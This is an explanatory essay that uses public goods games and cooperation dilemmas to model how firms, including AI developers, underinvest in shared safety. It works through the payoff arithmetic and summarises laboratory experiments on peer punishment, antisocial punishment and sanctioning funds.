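# Public Goods Games and Cooperation Dilemmas as Models of Collective Safety Investment

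## Shared safety as a Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game

In a public goods game, each player either keeps an endowment or pays it into a common pool. The pool grows by a fixed factor, and every player receives an equal share, including those who paid nothing. Economists and psychologists run the game in laboratories to find out when people contribute to something that benefits everyone. The game is a cooperation dilemma, a situation in which the choice that is best for each member of a group leaves the whole group worse off. The best-known cooperation dilemma is the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma.

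A company that spends on safety often pays the full cost while part of the benefit goes to competitors and strangers. This is true of an airline that screens its passengers' bags, a power company that trains its reactor crews and an AI developer that publishes a method for testing models. Someone who enjoys such a benefit without paying for it is a free rider. When every company waits for the others to pay, the industry may invest less in safety than its members would like. Game theorists use the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game to work out when this happens and what would induce the members to pay.

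According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the two-player game dates to early 1950, when RAND Corporation researchers Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded a couple of colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of a prosecutor who holds two robbers in separate cells. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both keep silent, both serve a token sentence on a lesser charge. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and spend longer in prison than if both had kept silent.

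### Which safety spending is a public good

Economists call a good public if one person's use leaves no less for others and the supplier cannot exclude people who do not pay. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give a stable climate and disease eradication as international examples and ask how far AI safety resembles them. Their argument for the resemblance is that a company pays the full cost of a safety measure but cannot capture the full benefit. Companies, research institutions and states can therefore all be tempted to rely on what others spend.

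Much safety spending still benefits the company that pays for it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains when such spending pays for itself. Customers will pay more for safer products if they prefer them and can identify them. A company that sells a dangerous product loses its reputation and may face lawsuits and fines. With perfect information and well-functioning markets, these forces would lead a company to spend the socially optimal amount on the safety of its products. Drug companies also gain by being early to market, but they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulators, courts and customers make them bear more of the cost of their failures.

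Competition can even push private safety spending too high, at least from the industry's point of view. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which one provider sells access to a language model and several competing firms build services on it. The firms bear the costs when the model misbehaves, as when a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. They generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because being safer lowers a firm's costs and raises its profit partly at its rivals' expense. This incentive is close to the opposite of free riding. The provider, however, may invest too little, because its safety training benefits every downstream firm but its access fees do not capture the full surplus. Tsoy's model covers only lower-impact errors and leaves out catastrophic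 risks, which customers and courts do the least to correct.

Private incentives to invest in safety weaken when the harm falls on people other than the company and its customers. Askell and colleagues give the example of a carmaker that recalled more than 8,000 vehicles in 2018 over a possible brake fault. Faulty brakes endanger pedestrians and other drivers as well as the carmaker's customers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies also have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. And because a company cannot pay more in damages than its assets allow, it may give too little weight to disasters that would cost more than that.

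An accident can also hurt companies that did not cause it. Askell and colleagues note that unsafe products can bring burdensome regulation on an industry, so a company that prevents an accident of its own also protects its competitors, and it cannot charge them for this. The shared good here is the industry's standing, and the firms themselves benefit from it. Harm to the public is a separate matter. A game among firms counts only the firms' payoffs, so it includes injury to outsiders only as far as the firms suffer lost sales, penalties or new rules as a result. Firms that cooperate perfectly could still invest less in safety than the public would want.

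Published research is the clearest public good on the list. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that there is probably less AI safety research than would be useful, because most of the cost comes up front and much of the benefit spills over to others. This is an inference from the economics of research in general, not a measurement of the shortfall. One suggested remedy is compulsory insurance through a body that AI firms or insurers own jointly, which would in effect make them all pay into a common research programme. Training data that makes models safer raises the same problem. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) argues that developers have reason to free ride on such data, but adds that whether collecting it puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage depends on how customers respond to safety, which needs more study. If customers reward safety strongly enough,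 a developer who cuts corners also loses market share.

A single piece of safety work can be both private and public. Blomquist and colleagues note that the computing power, money and specialists used in safety research are scarce and excludable, while the resulting knowledge tends to spread. They also distinguish work that is separate from a system's general ability, such as incident-response protocols and shutdown mechanisms, from work that tends to improve the system as well, such as reliability research. A developer will pay for reliability research without prompting because reliability sells, but publishing its methods helps competitors improve their products, so it has a reason to keep the methods secret.

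### Two firms and one dilemma

Suppose two firms each have a budget of $20 million. Each firm can spend its budget on safety work that helps the whole industry or keep it for its own products. Every $1 million that either firm spends on shared safety returns $0.8 million to each firm. Each cell in the table shows what the firm on the left ends up with, followed by what the other firm ends up with, in millions of dollars.

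| | Other firm contributes | Other firm keeps its budget |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm contributes** | 32, 32 | 16, 36 |
| **Firm keeps its budget** | 36, 16 | 20, 20 |

The four payoffs have traditional names. A player who defects while the other cooperates gets the temptation payoff T, here 36. Two cooperators each get the reward R, 32, and two defectors each get the punishment P, 20. A lone cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S, 16. Any game with the ordering T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

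If the other firm contributes, a firm gets 36 by keeping its budget and 32 by contributing. If the other firm keeps its budget, a firm gets 20 by keeping its own and 16 by contributing. Keeping the budget is better in both cases, so it is the dominant choice. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice, and the only equilibrium in this game is for both firms to keep their budgets. Each firm then gets 20, but each would have gotten 32 if both had contributed.

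As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, the argument requires players to know only their own payoffs, and those payoffs only have to be ranked. The players also do not have to be selfish. Two charities with different missions, or two governments that each care about their own citizens, can be in a Prisoner's Dilemma if their goals rank the four outcomes in this order.

People outside a Prisoner's Dilemma do not always benefit when the players cooperate. A price war is a Prisoner's Dilemma among sellers, but it benefits their customers, so competition law forbids sellers from agreeing to end it. Askell and colleagues argue that a race to cut safety is different because it harms the public as well as the firms. They say companies can cooperate on safety and still compete on everything else.

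### Four firms and a common pool

The public goods game extends the dilemma to any number of players and lets each choose how much to pay. Each of n players starts with y and contributes an amount g_i between zero and y. Player i then receives

payoff = y − g_i + a × (sum of all contributions).

The marginal per capita return, a, is the amount each player receives for every unit contributed to the pool. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019), a survey of experiments on cooperation, has the same formula, with a strictly between 1/n and 1. Because a is below 1, a player who contributes one more unit loses 1 − a, regardless of how much the others contribute. Contributing nothing is therefore the dominant strategy. But the group as a whole gets back a × n for each unit, which is more than 1 because a is above 1/n, so the total payoff is largest when everyone contributes everything.

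Suppose four firms each have a safety budget of 20, and a = 0.4. Each unit a firm contributes costs it a net 0.6 and gives the other three firms a combined 1.2.

| Firms contributing | Payoff of each contributor | Payoff of each free rider | Total for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |

If all four firms contribute their 20, the pool holds 80 and each firm gets 0.4 × 80 = 32. If none contributes, each keeps 20. A lone free rider keeps its 20 and gets 0.4 × 60 = 24 from the pool, for a total of 44, while the three contributors get 24 each. A lone contributor gets 0.4 × 20 = 8.

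When three firms contribute, each of them gets 24, more than the 20 it would get if nobody contributed, so a partial agreement can be worth having even with one firm outside it. The agreement is not stable, because any one of the three can raise its payoff from 24 to 36 by stopping its contributions while the other two continue. When only two firms contribute, each gets 16, which is less than the 20 it would get if nobody contributed.

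The connection with the Prisoner's Dilemma is exact. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) notes that a linear public goods game in a group of n is equivalent to each member playing n − 1 two-person games in which a cooperator pays a cost to give the other player a benefit. For the four firms, each unit a firm contributes is equivalent to giving 0.4 to each of the other three, at a cost of 0.2 per gift. This cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.5 will matter again when the firms meet repeatedly.

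The formula also quantifies the earlier distinction between public and private safety. Suppose that each unit of safety spending brings the firm an extra private return b, through higher sales or fewer lawsuits. The firm then contributes whenever a + b exceeds 1, which for the four firms requires b to be above 0.6. A liability rule that makes each firm bear enough of the cost of its own accidents can therefore end the dilemma without any agreement among the firms. A firm or state with an unusually large stake in safety may contribute even without a private return, because its own a exceeds 1. Blomquist and colleagues call such players a privileged group, a term from the economist Mancur Olson, and suggest that great powers may be such players in AI safety. They add that great powers acting separately can also set off a race, which would reduce the benefit.

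In practice, safety seldom rises in proportion to contributions. The first inspection at a plant probably prevents more harm than the hundredth. If so, each further contribution is worth less, and the temptation to free ride grows with the number of contributors. Other shared goods, called weakest-link goods, depend on the smallest contribution rather than the sum, and airline security is the standard example. The linear game omits both effects, but its incentive to defect is the same at every level of cooperation, which makes the effect of repetition easy to calculate.

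### What repetition can do

Firms in an industry usually interact for years. A firm that free rides this year may lose the others' contributions next year, and that prospect can be enough to keep it contributing. To see how strong the prospect must be, suppose the four firms repeat the game forever. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It can reflect impatience or the chance that there will be a next round.

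Suppose every firm follows the grim trigger strategy: it contributes its whole budget until anyone defects, and contributes nothing for ever after. John Nash described this strategy, and saw that it is an equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game, in his comments on a draft of Flood's RAND report. A firm that always contributes earns

32 + 32δ + 32δ² + … = 32 / (1 − δ).

A firm that defects now earns 44 once and 20 in every later round:

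44 + 20δ + 20δ² + … = 44 + 20δ / (1 − δ).

A firm loses the same amount on each unit it contributes, so a defecting firm does best to contribute nothing, and no other deviation needs checking. Contributing is at least as good as defecting when 32 ≥ 44(1 − δ) + 20δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. The defector gains 12 once and loses 12 in every later round, and the future losses at least match the gain if the firm gives the next round at least half the weight of the present one.

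The general case runs the same way. Per unit of budget, the one-off gain from defecting is 1 − a and the loss in each later round is a × n − 1. Contribution survives if

1 − a ≤ (a × n − 1) × δ / (1 − δ),

and rearranging this gives

δ ≥ (1 − a) / (a(n − 1)).

The right-hand side is the contributor's net cost per unit divided by the unit's benefit to everyone else, the same cost-to-benefit ratio as in the two-person gifts. The threat to stop contributing as punishment is also credible, because no firm gains by contributing alone once all the others have stopped.

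Large groups need only a little more patience than small ones if a × n stays the same. When a × n is 1.6, the required discount factor is 0.25 for two firms and 0.5 for four. For sixteen firms, with a = 0.1, it is 0.9 / (0.1 × 15) = 0.6, and it approaches 1 / 1.6 = 0.625 as the number of firms grows. Holding a × n constant means dividing a fixed total value among more firms. This arguably doesn't fit a published safety method, which loses no value when more firms read it. If a stays at 0.4 as the industry grows, sixteen firms need a discount factor of only 0.1. This arithmetic therefore doesn't support the common view that large groups cannot cooperate.

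One possible explanation is that the formula assumes every defection is visible at once. If cheating stays hidden for several years, the cheat collects 44 in each of them. The lag then replaces the single round in the formula, so δ raised to the number of years must be at least 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, cooperation can be sustained with a lag of six years but not seven. Wang and Zudenkova study repeated games in which group members see only whether the good was provided in earlier periods and must decide on that basis. Safety is often harder to observe, because a careful firm can have an accident and a careless one can go years without one. A firm that judges others by accidents alone will therefore sometimes punish the innocent, and under grim trigger one such mistake ends cooperation permanently. Askell and colleagues mention this danger, note that it may be unclear whether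 a company is keeping an agreement, and see value in some forgiveness.

The derivation also assumes that nobody knows when the game will end. If the firms knew which round was the last, none would have a reason to contribute in it, because there would be no future cooperation to lose. The same reasoning would then apply to the round before, and so on back to the first. Flood and Dresher's players nevertheless did not settle on constant defection in their hundred rounds, which Nash attributed to the difficulty of reasoning backwards through so many moves. Still, an approaching end weakens the case for cooperation. Askell and colleagues suggest that very rapid AI progress could make development more like a game played once, with less reason to cooperate.

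Firms also have to know their payoffs. A company that underestimates the danger of its own product will underestimate what it stands to lose if the others stop contributing. It may cut its safety spending without meaning to break any understanding with its competitors, who will have trouble telling whether the breach was deliberate.

Even if all the assumptions hold, repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Universal defection remains an equilibrium for every value of δ, because a firm that expects the others never to contribute loses by contributing itself. The only penalty available is also to stop contributing, which hurts the firms that contributed as well as the one that did not. Peer punishment, in which players give up some of their own payoff to reduce a particular free rider's, is one way to target the penalty.

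### Assurance, chicken and the choice of policy

Having two equilibria changes the nature of the problem. In the two-firm example, suppose each firm chooses one long-run policy, either to contribute on grim trigger terms or never to contribute. With δ = 0.5, the average payoffs per round, weighting later rounds less, are as follows.

| | Other firm plays grim trigger | Other firm never contributes |
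|---|---|---|
| **Firm plays grim trigger** | 32, 32 | 18, 28 |
| **Firm never contributes** | 28, 18 | 20, 20 |

A firm no longer gains by withholding its contribution from a partner that will contribute as long as it does, since it gets 32 by contributing and 28 by never contributing. If the partner never contributes, the firm still does better to keep its money. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each player wants to contribute only if the others will, so there is one equilibrium where all contribute and another where none do. The name "stag hunt" comes from a story in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare apiece. Some theorists think the stag hunt is a better model of human cooperation than the Prisoner's Dilemma. They argue that in a true Prisoner's Dilemma the cooperative outcome is not an equilibrium and the problem has no solution.

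In an assurance game, each player's choice depends on how confident it is that the others will cooperate. With the payoffs above, a firm should contribute if it thinks the chance that its partner will contribute is more than one in three. At δ = 0.3, still above the two-firm minimum of 0.25, it would have to be about 78 per cent sure. Two firms that want to cooperate and are patient enough to sustain cooperation can therefore still fail to do so.

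The game of chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. It also describes jobs that need only one volunteer. The textbook chapter *Social Dilemmas* gives the example of a busy parent who would like other parents to provide the food for a school party but would provide all of it alone rather than see the party fail. As a safety example, suppose two firms each have 20, and an incident-warning service costs 8 and is worth 12 to each firm once it exists. If both agree to pay, they split the cost.

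| | Other firm pays | Other firm does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm pays** | 28, 28 | 24, 32 |
| **Firm does not pay** | 32, 24 | 20, 20 |

Each firm does best to pay if it expects the other not to, and to hold back otherwise. The equilibria are the two outcomes in which exactly one firm pays. The worst result is that neither pays because each is waiting for the other to do so.

Which game the actors are playing decides what a given policy will do. Askell and colleagues express the choice through p, the chance a player gives to the other's cooperation. Cooperating pays when

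p × R + (1 − p) × S > p × T + (1 − p) × P.

Suppose a government or an industry body persuades a firm that its competitors will spend on shared safety. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma above, this doesn't change the firm's decision, since contributing lowers its payoff by 4 whatever the value of p. In the assurance game, it can be enough to make the firm contribute. In the game of chicken, it does harm by giving the firm a reason to stop contributing, because the firm contributes only if p is below one half. Askell and colleagues likewise argue that trust helps except in games like chicken.

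Solving a Prisoner's Dilemma requires changing the payoffs. Fines and liability lower what a defector gains, and customers who pay more for safe products raise what a cooperator earns even if nobody else cooperates. In an assurance game, inspections, published safety spending and public commitments may be enough, because they give each actor reason to expect the others to pay. In a game of chicken, the actors need a rule for who pays or how to divide the bill. Penalizing every non-payer would also work, but more actors would then pay than the job requires.

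It is hard to tell from outside whether firms face a Prisoner's Dilemma or an assurance game, because a firm that will never contribute and a firm that is waiting for assurance behave alike until somebody moves. Askell and colleagues treat it as an open question whether an AI race would produce a collective action problem at all. Much depends on how large the advantage of being first is, and in many industries late entrants have done better. Blomquist and colleagues are more willing to describe a Prisoner's Dilemma between states, in which each fears that if it invests in safety, a rival will put the same resources into offensive AI. Any change that solves a Prisoner's Dilemma also solves the corresponding assurance game, so a regulator who wrongly assumes a Prisoner's Dilemma would impose unnecessary sanctions but still get firms to cooperate, while one who wrongly assumes an assurance game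 would get promises that every firm has a reason to break.

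## Laboratory groups that can punish free riders

When people play a public goods game for money over several rounds, contributions usually start fairly high and then fall. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, cite a survey of twelve such experiments. Average first-round contributions were 40 to 60 per cent of the endowment, but 73 per cent of the 1,042 players contributed nothing in the last round. Neither pure selfishness nor unconditional generosity explains this decline, since selfish players who know when the game will end should contribute nothing from the start, and unconditionally generous players should keep contributing.

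### Why contributions decay

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, trace the decline in contributions to conditional cooperation, the willingness to contribute if others do. Many people are conditional cooperators, but they tend to give somewhat less than they expect others to give. Another possible explanation is that players need a few rounds to notice that free riding earns them more. The economist James Andreoni found evidence against this in 1988, when he restarted a game and contributions recovered even though the players had not forgotten the rules.

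Their 140 participants, students in Zurich, played in groups of four with 20 tokens each and a marginal per capita return of 0.4, the same numbers as the four firms in the previous section. Each student filled in a table showing how much they would contribute if the other three contributed an average of each whole number of tokens from 0 to 20. The table then determined the actual contribution of one randomly chosen member of each group, so careless answers could cost money. By this measure, 55 per cent of the students were conditional cooperators and 23 per cent were free riders who entered zero in every row. Another 12 per cent gave more as the others gave more up to a point, then gave less. The remaining 10 per cent fitted none of these types.

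The students' average table is close to a straight line:

contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × (average contribution of the others).

Suppose every member of a group follows this line and expects the others to repeat what they gave last round. If the group starts at 8 tokens, roughly where the real players started, contributions fall to 4.4 in the second round, 2.8 in the third and 2.1 in the fourth, and they settle near 1.7, even though nobody in the group is a free rider. If everyone matched the others exactly, contributions would stay at 8.

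The same students also played ten rounds in groups reshuffled each time, and stated each round how much they expected the others to give. Their contributions fell by about 0.6 tokens a round, more slowly than in the calculation. They gave more than their tables predicted, especially in the early rounds, and only partly adjusted their expectations towards what the others had just given. In Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations, expectations fell only when contributions did, so falling expectations alone could not explain the decline.

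Excluding the free riders from a group would therefore not be enough to keep contributions up. A conditional cooperator who feels let down can respond only by contributing less, which also hurts the members who did contribute, as grim trigger does.

### An experiment with punishment points

Fehr and Gächter gave players a more precise way to punish each other. Their 112 participants, students from many fields but not economics, played the same four-person game with the same payoffs. In the punishment condition, each round had a second stage in which players saw what each of the others had contributed and could assign them punishment points. Each point cut the target's first-stage earnings by 10 per cent, down to a minimum of zero. Players paid to assign points, and the price rose with the number they gave to the same target.

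| Points given to one player | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the punisher, in tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Cut in the target's earnings | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |

Every student played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in an order that varied between sessions. Some students stayed in the same group for all ten rounds of a condition, while others joined a new random group each round, usually drawn from 24 people. The players knew how many rounds each condition would last. They were anonymous, and the computer changed the order in which it listed the other members' contributions, so nobody could build a reputation or hold a grudge against a particular player.

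| | Average contribution, all rounds | Average contribution, last round | Players contributing nothing in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reshuffled groups, no punishment** | 3.7 | 1.9 | 75% |
| **Reshuffled groups, punishment** | 11.5 | 12.3 | 8% |
| **Fixed groups, no punishment** | 7.5 | 3.2 | 53% |
| **Fixed groups, punishment** | 17.0 | 18.2 | 0% |

In fixed groups with punishment, 82.5 per cent of the players contributed all 20 tokens in the last round, and eight of the ten groups came close to full cooperation. In one group, all four players gave nothing in the last round without punishment and everything in the last round with it. Reshuffled groups cooperated less and never settled on a standard. Their last-round contributions ranged from nothing to everything, and only 14 per cent of players chose the most common amount, 15 tokens. The incentives in the last round are the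 same in fixed and reshuffled groups, since nobody meets again, but the members of a fixed group had spent nine rounds learning what the others expected of them.

### Why the threat works

A selfish player would never use the punishment points. In the last round, a point costs tokens and brings the punisher no benefit, because the target has no later round in which to behave better. If everyone is selfish and knows it, the same backward reasoning as in any game with a known end then rules out both punishment and contributions in every round. The reason is even simpler in reshuffled groups, where the punisher pays and strangers benefit from any improvement in the target's behaviour. Fehr and Gächter also ran shorter sessions in which no two players ever met twice, and contributions did not differ significantly from those in the ordinary reshuffled groups.

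The option to punish made a difference because enough players punished at a loss, which selfish players would not do. Suppose three members contribute 20 tokens each and the fourth contributes nothing. As in the example of the four firms, the free rider earns 44 tokens and the others earn 24 each, whereas everyone would earn 32 under full cooperation. If each contributor assigns the free rider one punishment point, at a cost of one token, the free rider loses 30 per cent of 44, or 13.2 tokens, and ends up with 30.8. That is less than 32, so even a selfish player will contribute if he or she believes the others are willing to punish in this way.

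The timing of the changes supports this account. Contributions jumped in the first round after punishment became available, before anyone had received a punishment point, and dropped at once when it was no longer available. The threat was also credible, since players in fixed groups who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average. Players in these groups who were punished after contributing less than their whole endowment raised their contribution in the next round in 89 per cent of cases, by an average of 4.6 tokens.

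Fehr and Gächter think that anger drives the punishment. They asked 33 other students to imagine meeting a group member who had contributed 2 tokens when the rest had contributed 14, 16 and 18. On a scale from 1 to 7, the median anger was 6. When the others had contributed only 3, 5 and 7, it was 4. Students who imagined themselves as the free rider expected anger from the others, with a median of 7 in the first case and 4 in the second. Because the meetings were hypothetical, these answers do not prove that anger caused the punishment in the experiment. But they fit the way players punished, and they suggest that free riders can anticipate the threat of punishment.

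### What punishment costs the group

Punishment lowers the group's total earnings, because the free rider loses tokens that nobody else receives and the punishers pay to punish. In the example above, the group earned 116 tokens before any punishment. One punishment point from each contributor takes 13.2 tokens from the free rider and 3 from the punishers combined, so the total falls to 99.8. If the free rider contributes from then on, the group earns 128 tokens a round instead of 116, and by the second round after the punishment the extra earnings exceed the 16.2 tokens lost.

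Real players often punished harder than that. Suppose the free rider receives seven points, about the average for such a low contributor in the fixed groups. The free rider loses 30.8 tokens, and the contributors pay 8 if two of them give two points each and the third gives three. The group is left with 77.2 tokens, less than the 80 it would have had if nobody had contributed. It then needs four rounds of full cooperation to catch up with a group in which three members keep contributing alongside an unpunished free rider. In practice those three would probably cut their contributions, so the group that punished would catch up sooner.

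In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, groups earned about 40 per cent less with punishment than without it in the first round. Fixed groups were earning more with punishment by the fourth round, and reshuffled groups by the ninth. In the last round, the advantage was roughly 20 per cent in fixed groups and 10 per cent in reshuffled ones. Part of the advantage arose because earnings without punishment kept falling.

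Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton had fixed groups play for 50 rounds and published the results in 2008. Bryner reports in *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests* that players earned much more over the 50 rounds with punishment than without it. They contributed more, and once free riders knew that others would punish them, players rarely had to punish anyone. According to National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, cooperation weakened as the end approached, with some players risking free riding and others punishing with impunity. Gächter argues that the end of the experiment doesn't reflect real interactions very well.

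Fifty rounds do not settle the matter, however. Engelmann and Nikiforakis point out that the design restricted the punishment strategies open to players. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) add that punishment may reduce what a group can produce later. If hunters punish a companion who shirked in battle, they and the companion all have less energy for the next day's hunt, and a smaller catch weakens everyone further. Players in the standard experiment start each round with a fresh 20 tokens, but a company that has paid a large fine does not get its money back the following year. Since groups punish most in the early rounds, such losses could cancel the long-run gain.

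Players in these experiments also saw exactly what everyone had contributed. Ambrus and Greiner (2011) compared long games in which players saw contributions accurately with long games in which they saw them with some error. With accurate information, harsher punishment raised both contributions and average earnings after costs. With errors, an ordinary punishment option significantly lowered earnings, even in the long run, and a very severe option at best left earnings equal to those without punishment. This is a serious problem for shared safety because it is so hard to observe.

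### When players punish contributors

Players can also punish someone who contributed as much as they did or more, which is called antisocial punishment. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, measured it with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 participant pools, in cities including Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu, Athens and Muscat. The students played in fixed groups of four for ten rounds with punishment and ten without, again with 20 tokens and a return of 0.4. This time each punishment point cost the punisher one token and the target three. The researchers chose students of similar age and social background so that differences between the pools would be less likely to reflect differences in wealth or education.

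The student pools differed only slightly in how they punished free riders, but greatly in antisocial punishment, the punishment of people who had contributed as much as the punisher or more. Antisocial punishment was lowest in Boston and highest in Muscat, and in some pools it was as harsh as the punishment of free riders. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 29 per cent of the endowment in the least cooperative pool to 90 per cent in the most cooperative. Pools with more antisocial punishment contributed less, and in some of them punishment did not raise contributions at all. Most earlier experiments, including those by Fehr and Gächter, had taken place in the kind of society where antisocial punishment turned out to be rare.

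A little antisocial punishment can cancel the incentive that punishing free riders creates. In the earlier example, a free rider who received three punishment points ended up with 30.8 tokens, less than the 32 earned by contributing. If a contributor also has to expect one point, contributing earns only 28.8 tokens and free riding is better again. Herrmann and colleagues found a similar pattern across the pools, with low contributors responding less to the points they received where antisocial punishment was common (rank correlation −0.87). They suggest this may also be because people in some places feel less ashamed when others punish them for contributing little.

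Weak norms of civic cooperation and weak rule of law in a country both predicted more antisocial punishment. Sixteen groups of students are a weak basis for ranking countries, and the correlations do not show that better courts would change how people play. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* reports that the economist Herbert Gintis connected low antisocial punishment with democracy. It adds that China is a clear exception because it scores poorly on democratic measures but has relatively little antisocial punishment.

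Players sometimes punish the most generous contributors as well as free riders. In *Justine Effect*, Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues (2014) put 118 people into groups of twelve, where the highest contributor stands out more than in a group of four. Punishment nearly doubled average contributions. Players who gave little received the most punishment, and punishment fell as contributions rose, but it rose again among the top quarter of contributors. The highest contributors received about twice as many penalty marks as others above the median (0.31 against 0.16 on average), though both figures are small. Most of the players who punished them were low contributors, so they probably weren't trying to encourage more giving.

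Revenge accounts for some of this. Across the 16 pools, students who had received more punishment in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next. They did not know who had punished them, but could guess that it was probably a high contributor. Revenge is easier when players know who punished them. Kuběna and colleagues describe two experiments with a separate stage for punishing back. In one, by Nikos Nikiforakis, players learned who had punished them and by how much. In the other, by Matthias Cinyabuguma, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman, they learned only the total. Letting players punish back reduced antisocial punishment in the first stage, but antisocial punishment in the second stage offset the reduction.

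Most of these experiments hid the punishers' names, which is one way to prevent retaliation. Anonymity would be hard to preserve in an industry with a handful of large firms, where a company that suddenly loses a joint contract will have a good idea who was behind it. A firm that expects retaliation may overlook a competitor's poor safety work.

### Leaving the punishment to others

Second-order free riders contribute but never punish, so they benefit from the cooperation that punishers enforce without paying to enforce it. If they earn more than the punishers, the punishers may gradually stop punishing, and the original free riders then face no penalty.

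The problem is less serious in the example with three contributors, because one of them can gain by punishing alone. A single contributor can assign all three points at a cost of 4 tokens. If the free rider then contributes, the punisher's own earnings rise from 24 to 32, so the punishment pays for itself after one round. In a group that expects to stay together, even a selfish member might therefore punish if nobody else would. Each contributor would still prefer someone else to do it, so all three may wait. This resembles the game of chicken more than the Prisoner's Dilemma.

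Only 6 of the 118 participants in the study by Kuběna and colleagues never punished anyone, and Fehr and Gächter found that players punished strangers even in the last round, when they had nothing to gain. Punishment also costs less as it succeeds, because a group with no free riders needs none. But these experiments lasted an hour or two at modest stakes, so we cannot tell from them how long a company would keep paying to discipline its competitors.

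### Enforcing a harmful norm

Punishment pushes people towards whatever the punishers think is right, which may not be good for the group. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) changed only the marginal per capita return in the standard game. They set it at 0.2 in groups of four, so each unit contributed returned only 0.8 units to the group. Contributing therefore made the group poorer, and the best choice for everyone was to give nothing.

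Without punishment, players contributed 0.7 units a round on average. With punishment, they contributed 3.4. The extra contributions cost each player 10.8 units over the game, not counting the cost of the punishment. In a version where contributing neither helped nor harmed the group, punishment raised contributions from 1.6 to 5.6. High contributors did most of the punishing. They mainly said they wanted fairness or higher contributions, and there was almost no sign of revenge.

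Abbink and colleagues then showed the instructions to new participants and paid them for guessing which contributions most others would call appropriate. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate, although it was the only choice that did not waste money. This suggests that the players were following a norm that everyone should pay a fair share, even when the contributions were wasted. The method cannot rule out that they were acting on a private moral conviction instead. Either way, an industry whose members punish one another for skipping a procedure may follow a useless procedure as faithfully as a useful one. Someone therefore has to check that safety spending makes people safer before relying on peers to enforce it.

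### Central funds and chosen rules

A group can also pay a central body to do the punishing. In *The provision of a sanctioning system as a public good* (1986), the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi let the members of four-person groups contribute to a punishment fund as well as to the public good. The fund penalised the member who had contributed least. Players paid into it, and cooperation rose. Those who trusted other people less were particularly willing to pay for the fund, which reduced the need to rely on others' goodwill.

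Such a fund avoids several problems with peer punishment. Its rule determines who is liable, so an angry free rider cannot use it against the best contributor, and a penalised player has no individual punisher to retaliate against. It also reveals second-order free riders, because a member who fails to pay into the fund is visible even when there is nobody to punish. Under peer punishment, a member who would never punish looks the same as one who would, as long as everybody contributes.

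The drawback is that members have to pay for the fund every round. Suppose the four firms from the previous section each pay 1 for a central inspector. If all contribute fully, each ends up with 31 a round. Under peer punishment each could have 32, because peer punishment costs nothing when nobody has to punish. The inspector is better value when firms would otherwise have to punish each other often, or when they would often punish the wrong firm.

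Karl Sigmund and colleagues examined this trade-off in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (2010), a theoretical model in which players can stay out of the game and imitate strategies that earn more. A punishment fund won out over peer punishment when it also penalised people who contributed to the public good but not to the fund; otherwise, peer punishment did better. The fund brought more stability but somewhat lower income. An industry safety body probably also needs the power to penalise members who behave well but refuse to pay their dues.

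These designs impose a system on the players, but Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let players choose one in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions* (2006). Before each of 30 rounds, players joined either a community that allowed sanctions or one that did not. Most avoided sanctions at first, but over time nearly all of them moved to the community with sanctions, where contributions were high. Cooperation in the other community collapsed. The sanctions included rewards as well as punishments, and players could see how people in each community were doing. Companies can seldom compare their industry with and without sanctions, so they may take longer to accept them.

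Nonmonetary measures can also sustain cooperation. Chaudhuri (2010), in *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments*, surveys experiments in which groups kept contributions high through expressions of disapproval, advice from earlier players, or grouping cooperative people together. Such grouping directly helps conditional cooperators because it gives them partners whose high contributions they can match.

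### When punishment raises payoffs

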